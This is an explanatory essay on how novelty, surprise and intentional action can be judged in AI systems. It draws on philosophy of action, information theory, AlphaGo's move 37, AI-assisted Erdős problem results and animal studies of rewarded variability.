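# Novelty, surprise and agency in AI systems: judged by an outside observer or by the system itself

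## What novelty, surprise and intentional action mean

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Later writers have made that sentence the standard expression of the view that whatever a machine produces is really the work of its programmers. Lovelace herself thought the engine could produce results new to everybody, and denied only that it would originate them. She expected it to calculate quantities that nobody had calculated before, since a person can know which operations to order without having carried them out. She also thought that arranging mathematics for the engine would give people new insight into the mathematics.

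Just over a century later, Alan Turing (1950) took up the remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced what people now call the Turing test. He considered a version of it that says a machine can never do anything really new, and replied by asking who can be sure that their own original work did not simply develop from what a teacher taught them or follow from well-known principles. He thought it a better objection that a machine can never take anyone by surprise, and answered from experience that machines often surprised him. This was mostly because he calculated in a hurry, made assumptions, such as that two voltages were equal, and had forgotten them by the end of the experiment.

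Turing did not expect this to silence his critic, who would probably reply that the surprise came from a creative mental act of Turing's own and reflected no credit on the machine. Turing answered that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative mental act when the source is a man or a book. He also suspected that the objection rested on a fallacy, the assumption that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it grasps the fact. Elsewhere in the paper he described a program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

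The critic is right that surprise depends on the person surprised, and Turing's answer does not refute this. Someone who calculated more carefully would have been surprised less often by the same machines, and someone with the Manchester program on paper could have worked out its replies. Turing does show that the same is true when people cause the surprise, so surprise cannot be what separates those who originate things from mechanisms that do not. He also changed the subject slightly, since Lovelace had written about originating and the first objection was about newness, but he ended up defending the claim that machines can surprise people. None of this settles whether a machine or a person did the surprising thing on purpose.

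AI systems have given these distinctions practical importance. A system may do something unprecedented, or something an observer did not predict. An observer here is any person or program outside the system that predicts or judges its behaviour, such as a user, an expert, a developer or a monitoring program. The system may also monitor itself by comparing what it did with what it predicted, planned or would normally do. Its comparison and the observer's may give different results. It helps to ask separately who the behaviour was new to, who it surprised, and who or what controlled it.

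### Novelty needs a record, surprise needs a predictor

Psychologists, neuroscientists and engineers have often used "novel" and "surprising" more or less interchangeably. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, argue that this is a mistake because detecting each one takes different mechanisms. To detect novelty, a person or program has to check a memory in some way and find no match. Surprise occurs when an event conflicts with an expectation that past experience has already shaped, so detecting it doesn't require that search.

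Novelty and surprise can occur separately. Snow is new to a child who has never seen it, but she expects it if she heard the forecast the night before. A woman who believes her brother is in Australia is surprised to find him in her kitchen, even though she has known him all her life.

Calling something new therefore means little until we specify the record it is compared with. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, whose work Barto and colleagues review, distinguished between things a creature has never met and things it has not met for a few days or minutes. He also distinguished a stimulus with some wholly new feature from familiar features in a new arrangement, and he doubted that adults meet much that is new in every respect. Even a bizarre nonsense figure consists of lines, angles and curves that its viewer has seen many times. Similarly, nearly every word in a new sentence is old, so whether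 the sentence counts as new depends on whether the record holds words, sentences or ideas. Engineers who build novelty detectors have to make this choice numerically. One common method sorts past items into clusters and flags an item as new if it lies too far from the centre of every cluster, so somebody has to decide how to measure distance and how far is too far. The set of past behaviours used for comparison is called the reference class, and changing it can change whether a behaviour counts as new.

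Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, drew the most widely used distinction of this kind in her 1990 book *The Creative Mind*. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the mind that has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before. A schoolgirl who proves Pythagoras's theorem without ever having seen a proof has done something P-creative, even if her proof is two thousand years old. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative. Boden thought P-creativity was more important for understanding how minds work, because the girl's thinking would have been the same if she had been the first to find the proof. Boden also required a creative idea to be surprising and valuable. That may be a fair account of creativity, but it combines properties that can occur separately, as in the examples of the snow and the brother.

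### Measuring surprise

Information theory measures the surprise of an event by its surprisal. If a predictor gave the event probability p, its surprisal is −log₂ p bits. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and each further halving adds 1 bit. An event the predictor thought certain has a surprisal of 0. Because of the logarithm, the surprisals of independent events add up, so any sequence of five fair coin tosses has a surprisal of 5 bits.

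Entropy is the surprisal that a predictor should expect on average. To calculate it, take every event the predictor considers possible, multiply its surprisal by its probability, and add the results:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that almost always lands heads has an entropy close to zero, because heads has hardly any surprisal and tails, which has a lot, almost never comes up.

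Suppose a delivery robot turns into an alley at a junction. Its route planner had rated the alley and the main road equally good and was set to choose each with probability 1/2. A supervisor who had watched the robot take the main road every morning had given the alley a probability of 1/1000. The turn has a surprisal of log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, under the supervisor's probabilities and 1 bit under the planner's, and neither value is more correct than the other.

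The supervisor gave the main road a probability of 999/1000, so the entropy, or average expected surprisal, was about 0.01 bits, while the actual surprisal was about 10 bits. For the planner, both were exactly 1 bit, so the outcome was not unusual by its predictions. The robot's motor controller may register a larger surprisal than the supervisor if the wheels slip on ice that the supervisor can see but the robot's sensors cannot detect. A high surprisal on one occasion does not show that a predictor was wrong, because events with a probability of 1/1000 should happen about once in a thousand tries. Determining which of two predictors does better requires a run of cases.

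It is well known that surprisal doesn't always match what people find surprising. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, every combination has a chance of about one in 14 million, which gives a surprisal of nearly 24 bits. Yet people would be astonished to see 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and would not be surprised by 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41. Barto and colleagues report an explanation by the theorist Günther Palm, in which surprise depends on how the observer describes the outcome and how probable it is that any outcome would fit that description. "The first six numbers or the last six" fits two of the 14 million possible draws, whereas "a jumble" fits nearly all of them. Barto and colleagues find the idea intriguing but say they don't yet know exactly how it relates to the more familiar measures. Under Palm's account, anyone who reports a surprise has to say what was surprising about the event.

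Many statistical systems estimate how probable each possible input is and call an input novel if its probability is very low, which equates novelty with high surprisal. Barto and colleagues object that such a system must be able to represent every possible observation in advance to assign it any probability, even zero. An observation that fits none of the system's existing categories would be new in the fullest ordinary sense, but the system could not assign it a probability.

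### Three accounts of what makes something an action

Comparing an event with past records can show that it is novel, and comparing it with a prediction can show that it is surprising, but neither comparison shows that anyone acted. An avalanche, for example, can be both unprecedented and unforeseen. Philosophers of action ask what makes an event something an agent did, and three of their answers are relevant to machines.

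In a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Donald Davidson argues that a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action. Someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude to actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing whim) and believes that this action is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair the primary reason. He requires it to cause the action because people often have reasons that they do not act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda and believes that he can get both at Gus the barber's. If he went for the haircut, his wish for a haircut caused him to go, even though he also wanted the soda.

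Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, starts from a question. Intentional actions are those about which it makes sense to ask the agent "Why?", in the sense that looks for a reason for acting, and the question fails to apply if the agent answers "I did not know I was doing that". The knowledge she has in mind is of a peculiar sort, because the agent has it without observation. A bystander has to look at the page to find out what someone is writing, and the writer does not. (Whether agents must always know what they are doing is a matter of dispute, which returns with systems that predict their own choices.)

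In a 1978 paper, Harry Frankfurt looked at what happens during an action instead of what came before it. One of Davidson's own examples shows why the earlier causes may not be enough. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. The right desire and belief have caused the right movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Frankfurt thought the missing element was guidance, which means that the agent controls the movement as it happens and is ready to correct it. A driver coasting downhill with idle hands and feet is still guiding the car if he would steer or brake should it start to go wrong. Guidance does not take much intellect. According to an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a spider walking across a table controls its own legs, whereas a person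 who sneezes or thrashes in a seizure is normally passive throughout.

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to being merely the place where events happen, and some accounts require less for it than others. Frankfurt holds that a spider has it. Davidson's account requires beliefs and attitudes that many people would hesitate to attribute to a spider or to software.

An example in Anscombe's book also separates two ways behaviour can conflict with what was in the agent's mind. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the notes. A plan works like the shopping list, and a forecast works like the detective's notes. If an AI system's self-monitoring reports that its output did not match its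 plan, the system failed to do what it set out to do. If the output did not match a prediction, the system may have acted as it should and only forecast its own behaviour badly.

### Intentional under a description, and voluntary

Davidson describes a man who comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that somebody is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man intentionally flipped the switch and turned on the light, but he did not intentionally alert the prowler, even though that was the same act. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the Oedipus story, Oedipus intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father. An act is therefore intentional only under a description, and an intentional action is one that the agent did, under at least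 one description, for a reason or as part of a plan.

The questions "did the system mean to do that?" and "was that surprising?" are both incomplete until we specify how "that" is described. Suppose a chatbot answers a customer's question with a joke that insults her. It may have produced the joke in pursuit of some goal without representing the insult at all. An observer is usually startled by an act under one particular description, such as "it insulted her", and that description need not appear in the system's plan. But the whole reply isn't an accident just because nobody planned the insult.

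"Voluntary" is a wider term than "intentional", since people do many things voluntarily without intending anything by them. An action is voluntary when it is under the agent's control and not an accident, a reflex or the result of compulsion. *Anscombe's Account of Voluntary Action in Intention* (Narboux, 2020) goes through the cases Anscombe classed as voluntary. Someone who is fiddling, and who says when asked why that he was just fiddling, moves his fingers voluntarily rather than intentionally. So does someone tying her shoelaces, who doesn't think about what each finger is doing but could say if she considered it. Contractions of the gut are involuntary, and so is the jerk the body sometimes gives when falling asleep.

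The boundary is unclear. Anscombe says elsewhere in the same book that "for no particular reason" is an acceptable answer to her question "Why?", which seems to make idle fiddling intentional after all, and Narboux describes commentators who resolve this conflict in opposite ways. He suggests that idle movements are voluntary only in a physiological sense, meaning that the person could have held still but reasoning played no part in the movement.

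Foreseen side effects cause a sharper disagreement. A man earns his living by pumping water into the cistern of a house. He learns that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping because it is his job, though he doesn't want anyone dead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he poisons the household intentionally, even though he does not intend to. Anscombe held that his answer ("I didn't care about that") is not the kind that marks an action as intentional, and on Narboux's reading she classed the poisoning as merely voluntary. On either view he controls what he is doing, and nobody would excuse him just because the deaths were not part of his plan. When an AI system foresees a harmful side effect and goes ahead, the word we choose matters less than what the system was aiming at and what it could have refrained from doing.

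An action can match a person's intention without being intentional, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a person who intends to be smiling and is smiling, but involuntarily, and a person who intends to skip breakfast and does so because he forgot about it. A self-monitoring process that only checked the result against the plan would wrongly count both as intentional. To avoid this mistake, it would also need information about how the result came about.

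### How a language model produces text

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It turns the text so far into numbers and passes them through a neural network, a very large calculation whose adjustable settings, called weights, come from training. The network gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. After the words "She poured the tea into the", a model might give "cup" a probability of 1/2, "pot" 1/10, and "piano" far less than 1/1000. In a separate step called sampling, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again for the next token. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are drawn. Training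 first adjusts the weights on an enormous body of existing writing to lower the surprisal of each token that actually came next. Post-training adjusts them further, using example conversations and ratings or automatic checks of the model's answers, until the program behaves like an assistant and no longer just continues whatever text it receives. The program still scores and draws tokens in the same way after post-training, but the probabilities shift from approximating what some writer would have put next towards what the developers want an assistant to say.

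## AlphaGo's move 37 and the Erdős problems: new to whom?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a computer program, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. DeepMind, a London company that Google owned, had built the program. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. AlphaGo won four games, but people still talk mostly about the 37th move of the second game.

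AlphaGo, playing black, abandoned a group of stones in the lower half of the board and placed a stone just beneath a lone white stone elsewhere, a move Go players call a shoulder hit. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a Wired report that the move might have made sense in another situation, but that nobody expected it at that place and time. Fan Hui, the European champion, said "It's not a human move" and that he had never seen a human play it. Google Arts & Culture describes a commentator double-checking his screens in case of a mistake. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls that other professionals also took the move for an error at first. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, said in MIT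 Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) that the move surprised AlphaGo's makers too.

Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, points out in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021) that move 37 itself did not surprise the general public. Most people had no expectation about where the stone should go. If anything surprised them, it was that a machine could surprise the experts.

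### How unlikely the move was, and how good

AlphaGo calculated separately how likely a human was to play a move and how likely the move was to win. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015, and the version that played Lee had a similar design. One of AlphaGo's neural networks learned from 30 million positions in games that people had played on an internet Go server. Given a position, it outputs a probability P for every legal move, and it was trained to give a high probability to the move the human had played. On positions held back from training, its top choice matched the human's move 57% of the time. P is therefore a forecast of what a strong human would play, whether or not the move is good.

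AlphaGo estimates how good a position is in two ways and combines the results. A second network, trained on the program's games against itself, predicts who will win. AlphaGo also plays the position out to the end with fast, partly random moves and checks who won.

A search brings the forecast and the evaluations together. The program runs a large number of simulated continuations from the current position, and at each step it follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through that move so far, and u is a bonus that encourages exploration:

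u ∝ P / (1 + N)

N is the number of simulations that have already tried the move. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the highest N.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 1/5 for the move most humans would choose and 1/10,000 for an odd one. The popular move starts with a bonus 2,000 times as large, so the search tries it first. But each visit shrinks that bonus, and after 1,999 visits it equals the odd move's starting bonus. By then the difference between the two moves depends almost entirely on Q. If the odd move leads to better positions, the search runs more and more simulations of it, and AlphaGo plays it.

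Something like this must have happened at move 37. Google's account, written just after the match, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, a surprisal of about 13.3 bits. It doesn't report how highly AlphaGo's search rated the move, but the program always plays the most visited move, and a move with such a small P can become the most visited only if its Q is high. Bailey's *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* makes the same argument. Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, likewise said in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that human-like preferences guide the search at first, and that the program can override them if it finds moves with better outcomes.

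Move 37 was improbable under the program's model of human play, but it was still the program's own choice. These facts are consistent because P predicts what human players will do, much as the detective's notes in Anscombe's example record what the shopper buys, while the result of the search determines what AlphaGo plays, as the shopping list guides the shopper. People were startled by "a move no human would play", but AlphaGo did not select it under that description, since a low P counts against a move in the search.

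Fan Hui later said that AlphaGo's decisions are free of human tradition because it learns the game for itself. That describes its successors, which learned from self-play alone, better than the program that played Lee, which guided its search with a network trained to imitate human players. Silver and colleagues had also tried a stronger network, trained to win, but found that the search worked better with the imitation. They presume this is because humans consider a more diverse set of promising moves.

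Lee won only the fourth game, with move 78, which Google also put at 1 in 10,000. Maddison said that this one surprised AlphaGo. Both moves had a surprisal of 13.3 bits, but AlphaGo's search had examined and chosen move 37, whereas Lee chose move 78. The bonus formula suggests why move 78 could do damage, since a search that spends few simulations on replies with a low P leaves the program badly prepared when the opponent plays one.

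Some of the moves inside the search are random, so Bailey asks whether the same program would have played move 37 again in the same position. That is hard to say, but the move's merit did not depend on chance. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a later Go program, KataGo, analysed the game and would have played the same move after one other exchange of moves.

### What counts as a new move

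Fan Hui, an expert player, was relying on his memory when he said he had never seen a human play the move. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) instead used a database of professional games from 1950 to 2021. In each game, they looked for the first move that made the whole sequence of moves so far different from every earlier game in the database. More than half of these novel moves came before move 10, and 99% of openings were new by move 21.

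By this measure, move 37 would almost certainly have been new wherever AlphaGo had put the stone, and so would Lee's reply. The experts must have had a looser reference class in mind, such as similar shoulder hits in similar positions. Hassabis says in the Google Arts & Culture piece that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, and that a move counts as creative only if it also works.

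Shin and colleagues studied what happened to human play after AlphaGo. For 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 moves of each game, they used KataGo to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. A move as good as KataGo's scored 100, and a move that lowered the chance of winning by three percentage points scored 97. They measured novelty by how early in the game the first novel move came.

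Quality had barely improved for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–17. Novelty had been drifting down, as expected when a growing database leaves fewer openings unplayed, but it jumped too. The two changes were connected. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, so novel moves were on average almost as good as familiar ones, only about 0.09 points behind.

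To test whether professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues removed every human move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. Quality and novelty both still rose. They also generated 600,000 moves of program-against-program play, inserted them into the database as if they were older than AlphaGo's victory, and recalculated which human moves were new. The trend hardly changed. This is good evidence against simple copying, although the inserted games can only be a sample of what players may have seen while practising with programs in private. The study cannot show whether novelty caused the better play, and Shin and colleagues leave that question open. Professionals did say that AlphaGo had changed what they were willing to try. Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, said "No move is impossible to play anymore" in remarks published by Google DeepMind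 (2017).

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched it for concepts, rather than individual moves, that human chess lacks, and taught them to grandmasters. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the procedure in detail.

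A concept in this study is a direction in the network's internal activity, the long list of numbers it computes for each position. The researchers looked for directions that consistently separated the continuation AlphaZero's search chose from the worse ones it considered. They then discarded any concept they could not teach to a weaker, earlier version of the network, which removed 97.6% of them. To test novelty, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it more accurately than patterns from the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

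Four of the world's strongest grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. The sample is tiny, each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, and no comparison group practised without the solutions. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the move AlphaZero would have made. Still, all four players improved, which suggests that they could learn at least some of the concepts.

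It is harder to establish whether they were new to chess. The filter compares concepts with 17,184 human positions as AlphaZero's network represents them, not with everything chess players know. In one puzzle, the key idea was a bishop move that provokes a weakness in the opponent's pawns. The researchers acknowledge that this idea is familiar from human play, and suggest that the new part may be a queen sacrifice that the weakness made possible several moves later.

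### The problems that GPT-5 did not solve

It can be surprisingly hard to find out whether a mathematical result is new. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, began collecting them on a website and marking each one as open or solved.

On 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that the company's model GPT-5 was superhuman at searching the literature and had just "solved" Erdős problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten such problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that it had "found solutions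 to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades.

Bloom objected publicly, as The Decoder reported, and Weil deleted the post. On Bloom's site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published but that Bloom had missed.

Bubeck had said plainly in his first post that the solution to problem 339 was 20 years old. Weil changed "listed as open" to "previously unsolved" in his announcement. The columnist Parmy Olson therefore put the blame in the wrong place when she wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) that the model had taken answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". Bubeck later explained, in a statement quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus, that he had been excited about tools that help researchers navigate existing knowledge, not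 about discoveries that an AI made on its own.

The same mistake is easy to make in good faith. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, who was working with his friend Liam Price, posted a proof of problem 333 that they had obtained from a newer model, GPT-5.2. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a language model had by itself solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), which tells this story, also describes a result that gives some idea of how common such cases are. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had gone through 700 problems marked open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

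### Results that were new to mathematics

Barreto and Price next tried problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others. By 4 January 2026 they had solved it using GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make problems seem easier than they were. A result can evidently be new to the mathematical literature even when the system that produced it was misled about how hard the problem was.

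The first AI proof that Quanta Magazine counts as historically significant came on 20 May 2026. In 1946 Erdős had made a conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and most mathematicians believed it. An internal OpenAI model disproved it by constructing a counterexample with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to one of the leading journals "without any hesitation". The model had found a new use for old tools, much as AlphaGo had startled Go experts by playing a familiar type of move in an unexpected place. As in Go, people quickly built on the idea. Mathematicians improved the result within weeks, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of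 another Erdős conjecture.

Some of the people behind the Erdős results have described who did what. Price asks a chatbot for a solution, gives the answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeats this until the solution looks workable. According to Quanta Magazine, he doesn't think he knows enough mathematics to verify the results himself, so Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can. A May 2026 paper by Price, Barreto, the mathematician Terence Tao and others resolved problem 1196, about collections of whole numbers in which no number divides any other.

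Wouter van Doorn works for a customer service company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics. "A lot of my recent papers should be mostly credited to AI", he told the magazine, explaining that he had not come up with the ideas in them. His own part is to understand, simplify and generalise those ideas. This is only his testimony, but it goes against his interest, since researchers normally gain by taking credit for ideas.

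### New to the system itself

All of this concerns what is new to other people. "New to the system" is also ambiguous. It can mean that something was absent from the system's training data, that the system had never produced it before, or that the system itself assigned it a low probability.

A developer can search the training data to check whether something was absent from it. This works for exact wording but much less well for ideas, which may appear in another notation, another language or a paper about something else. Outsiders usually cannot search the data, so they rely on dates. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a set of 68 important problems, chosen by Bloom, that were open as of August 2026. No solution was known then, and Epoch AI reasons that a model whose training data ends before that date cannot have learned one. That is probably right for problems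 that experts have studied this heavily, but the date does not rule out a published solution that nobody had noticed. The 1977 paper that settled problem 333 had been available for decades while the problem was listed as open.

People may already know an idea that is missing from a system's training data. AlphaZero's training contained no human chess games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its network. AlphaZero had learned these concepts on its own, as Boden's schoolgirl did with Pythagoras's theorem.

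Finding out whether a system has produced something before means checking its past outputs. This is easy for AlphaGo's match games, but a language model runs as many separate copies for different users, and no user sees what the others receive. Scientific American describes two groups of researchers who submitted papers proving the same result on the same day in 2026. Both credited the core ideas to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. A member of each group had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month, which partly explains the coincidence. But at most one of the two outputs was the model's first, and neither group could have told from its own conversation whether its output was the first. A model may also have found an idea during training, in an attempt that nobody saved.

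This sense of "new" can depend only on which result came first. Epoch AI let an early version of GPT-6 Astra attempt problem 74 six times, and it found a counterexample every time. Only the first was new to the model's record, but the other five attempts may have involved just as much discovery if they started without access to that record.

The remaining sense, improbability under the system's own distribution, looks the easiest to measure because the system computes the probabilities itself, but the first difficulty is deciding which distribution to use. Move 37 had a probability of 1 in 10,000 under AlphaGo's forecast of human play, but it came first in the distribution of AlphaGo's simulations over possible moves. Whether the move was unlikely "for AlphaGo" therefore depends on which of the two is used.

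Adding up the surprisals of all the tokens in a language model's output makes every long text look improbable. A 1,000-token proof with an average surprisal of 1 bit per token has a total of 1,000 bits, and so does a dull business letter of the same length and predictability. The relevant probability is that of the idea, summed over every possible text that would express it, and nobody can list those texts.

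The alternative is to run the system repeatedly and count how often the idea appears. In Epoch AI's attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved problem 126 four times out of four, problem 1 twice out of four, and problems 548 and 571 once out of three each. Solving problem 126 was evidently a typical outcome for the model under those conditions, however new the solution was to mathematics. Three attempts are too few to estimate the success rate for problems 548 and 571 reliably. If the true chance of success is one in three, three attempts in a row will still fail about 30% of the time. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so testing for very rare ideas this way would be too expensive. The figures also depend on the setup, since Epoch AI varied the budget and the tools between attempts.

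### Was it already in the rules?

An older objection to calling any of these results new is that the machine only picked out something that already existed. The rules of Go had always allowed move 37, and a theorem that follows from axioms was in a sense there from the start.

This is true, but it applies equally to Lee's move 78 and to every theorem a human has proved. It also conflates what the rules determine with what anybody has found. Turing suspected a similar fallacy behind the claim that machines cannot surprise anyone. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions on a Go board, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so almost none of them have ever appeared in a game or in anyone's head. A move or proof can therefore be new to the record of games or proofs even if the rules have always permitted it.

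A more modest version of the objection concerns the kind of novelty. Delacroix accepts that move 37 forced experts to rethink the game, but she reserves originality in Lovelace's sense for those who can question and change the conventions they work within, in a way others can still understand. She argued in 2021 that learning machines lacked this ability. Hassabis sets a similar standard for what he calls true invention, which would require a system to come up with a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just a new strategy for it. Move 37 falls short of that standard, as does the unit distance counterexample, which follows the ordinary rules of proof. But so does nearly everything that professional Go players and mathematicians do, and nobody concludes that their best moves and theorems aren't new.

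## Animals rewarded for variety, and computer choosers judged voluntary

Anyone can play an original move in Go by playing at random, as Hassabis pointed out, so an observer can infer little about control from originality alone. Observers may still take unpredictable behaviour as a sign that someone is choosing freely. Some psychologists have rewarded animals for doing things they had not done before, to see whether variety responds to rewards as other behaviour does. Others have asked people to watch computer-generated choices and judge how voluntary they looked.

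### Porpoises and pigeons

Animal trainers normally reward a trick that they want to see again. In a study that Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly published in 1969, trainers rewarded porpoises only for flips, swims, turns and other movements that they had not rewarded before. Neuringer and Jensen (2010), in *Operant Variability and Voluntary Action*, report that some of the animals eventually produced movements unlike any seen in the species. *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins* traces the idea to Karen Pryor's work with rough-toothed dolphins in the early 1960s.

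Under such a rule, a movement counts as new if it isn't in the trainers' record. A porpoise that had invented a spin overnight, unseen, could still have earned a fish for it in the morning. The trainers also had to decide when two movements were the same, since a jump with a slight tilt might be a new jump or a sloppy version of an old one. The claim that some movements were new to the species relies on a much larger record of whatever people happened to have seen these animals do.

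In 1985 Page and Neuringer used a rule that a computer could apply exactly. A pigeon pecked eight times at two keys, left and right, giving 256 possible sequences. It received food if its sequence differed from those of the previous five trials, and a short timeout if it repeated one of them. A sequence could earn food again six trials later, so "new" meant only "not done recently". The birds varied their pecks widely and earned food on most trials.

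Irregular food might itself make pigeons vary their pecks, so the experimenters added another phase with the same birds. Food and timeouts now came in the same order as before, whatever the birds pecked. If the twelfth trial of an earlier session had ended with food, so did the twelfth trial of the matching session. The birds now tended to peck the same key over and over, and varied much less than when food depended on variety. Since the food was just as irregular in both phases, irregularity cannot explain the earlier variety.

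Psychologists call behaviour operant if its consequences control it, as when a rat presses a lever more often because pressing brings food. Neuringer claims that variability can be operant too. In one experiment, pigeons learned to repeat a fixed sequence when the keys were lit blue and to vary their sequences when the keys were red, and they reversed this when the experimenters swapped the colours. The experimenters also raised the number of earlier trials from which a sequence had to differ. As this number went from 1 to 50, the birds' variability rose until it approached that of a random process.

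*A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* disputes what the comparison phase shows. Animals vary their behaviour when something that used to earn food stops earning it. Under the five-trial rule, a sequence stopped earning food whenever a bird repeated it, but in the comparison phase a bird could repeat one sequence indefinitely and still get food now and then. The birds may therefore have varied because repeated sequences kept failing to earn food, without learning that variety earned it.

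A rat experiment by Grunow and Neuringer is evidence against this explanation, though it doesn't rule it out. They required a different level of variety from each of four groups, then made food scarcer. If a lack of food simply caused variation, all the groups should have varied more. The group with the lowest requirement did, but the group with the highest requirement varied less. Under both explanations, how much an animal varies depends on what happens when it repeats itself, but they differ on whether reward selects variety directly.

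The pigeons do not seem to have met the rule by remembering what they had done. Page and Neuringer required each sequence to differ from the last three, and lengthened the sequences from four pecks to six and then eight. Longer sequences should be harder for a bird that relies on memory but easier for one that pecks at random, because they are less likely to repeat by chance. A random pecker would succeed on about 82% of trials with four pecks, 95% with six and 99% with eight. The pigeons also did better as the sequences grew longer. Similarly, rats that had drunk alcohol became much worse at repeating a fixed sequence but could vary their sequences as well as before.

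Neuringer and Jensen caution that no set of tests can prove a process random, because a fixed procedure such as calculating the digits of π also produces random-looking output. But the results suggest that an animal can keep producing sequences not yet in the experimenter's record without consulting any record of its own.

### A dot that gambles

Neuringer and Jensen think this ability helps explain what makes behaviour voluntary. Voluntary behaviour usually serves a purpose, which makes it predictable, but people also think an observer cannot always predict it. As philosophers have long objected, random behaviour alone is not control, but it can serve a purpose. Some submarine captains in the Second World War threw dice to choose the angle of a turn so that the enemy could not predict it. Such a captain intentionally made an unpredictable turn, but did not intend that particular angle until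 the dice had fallen. Neuringer and Jensen propose that behaviour looks voluntary when its predictability changes to suit the circumstances.

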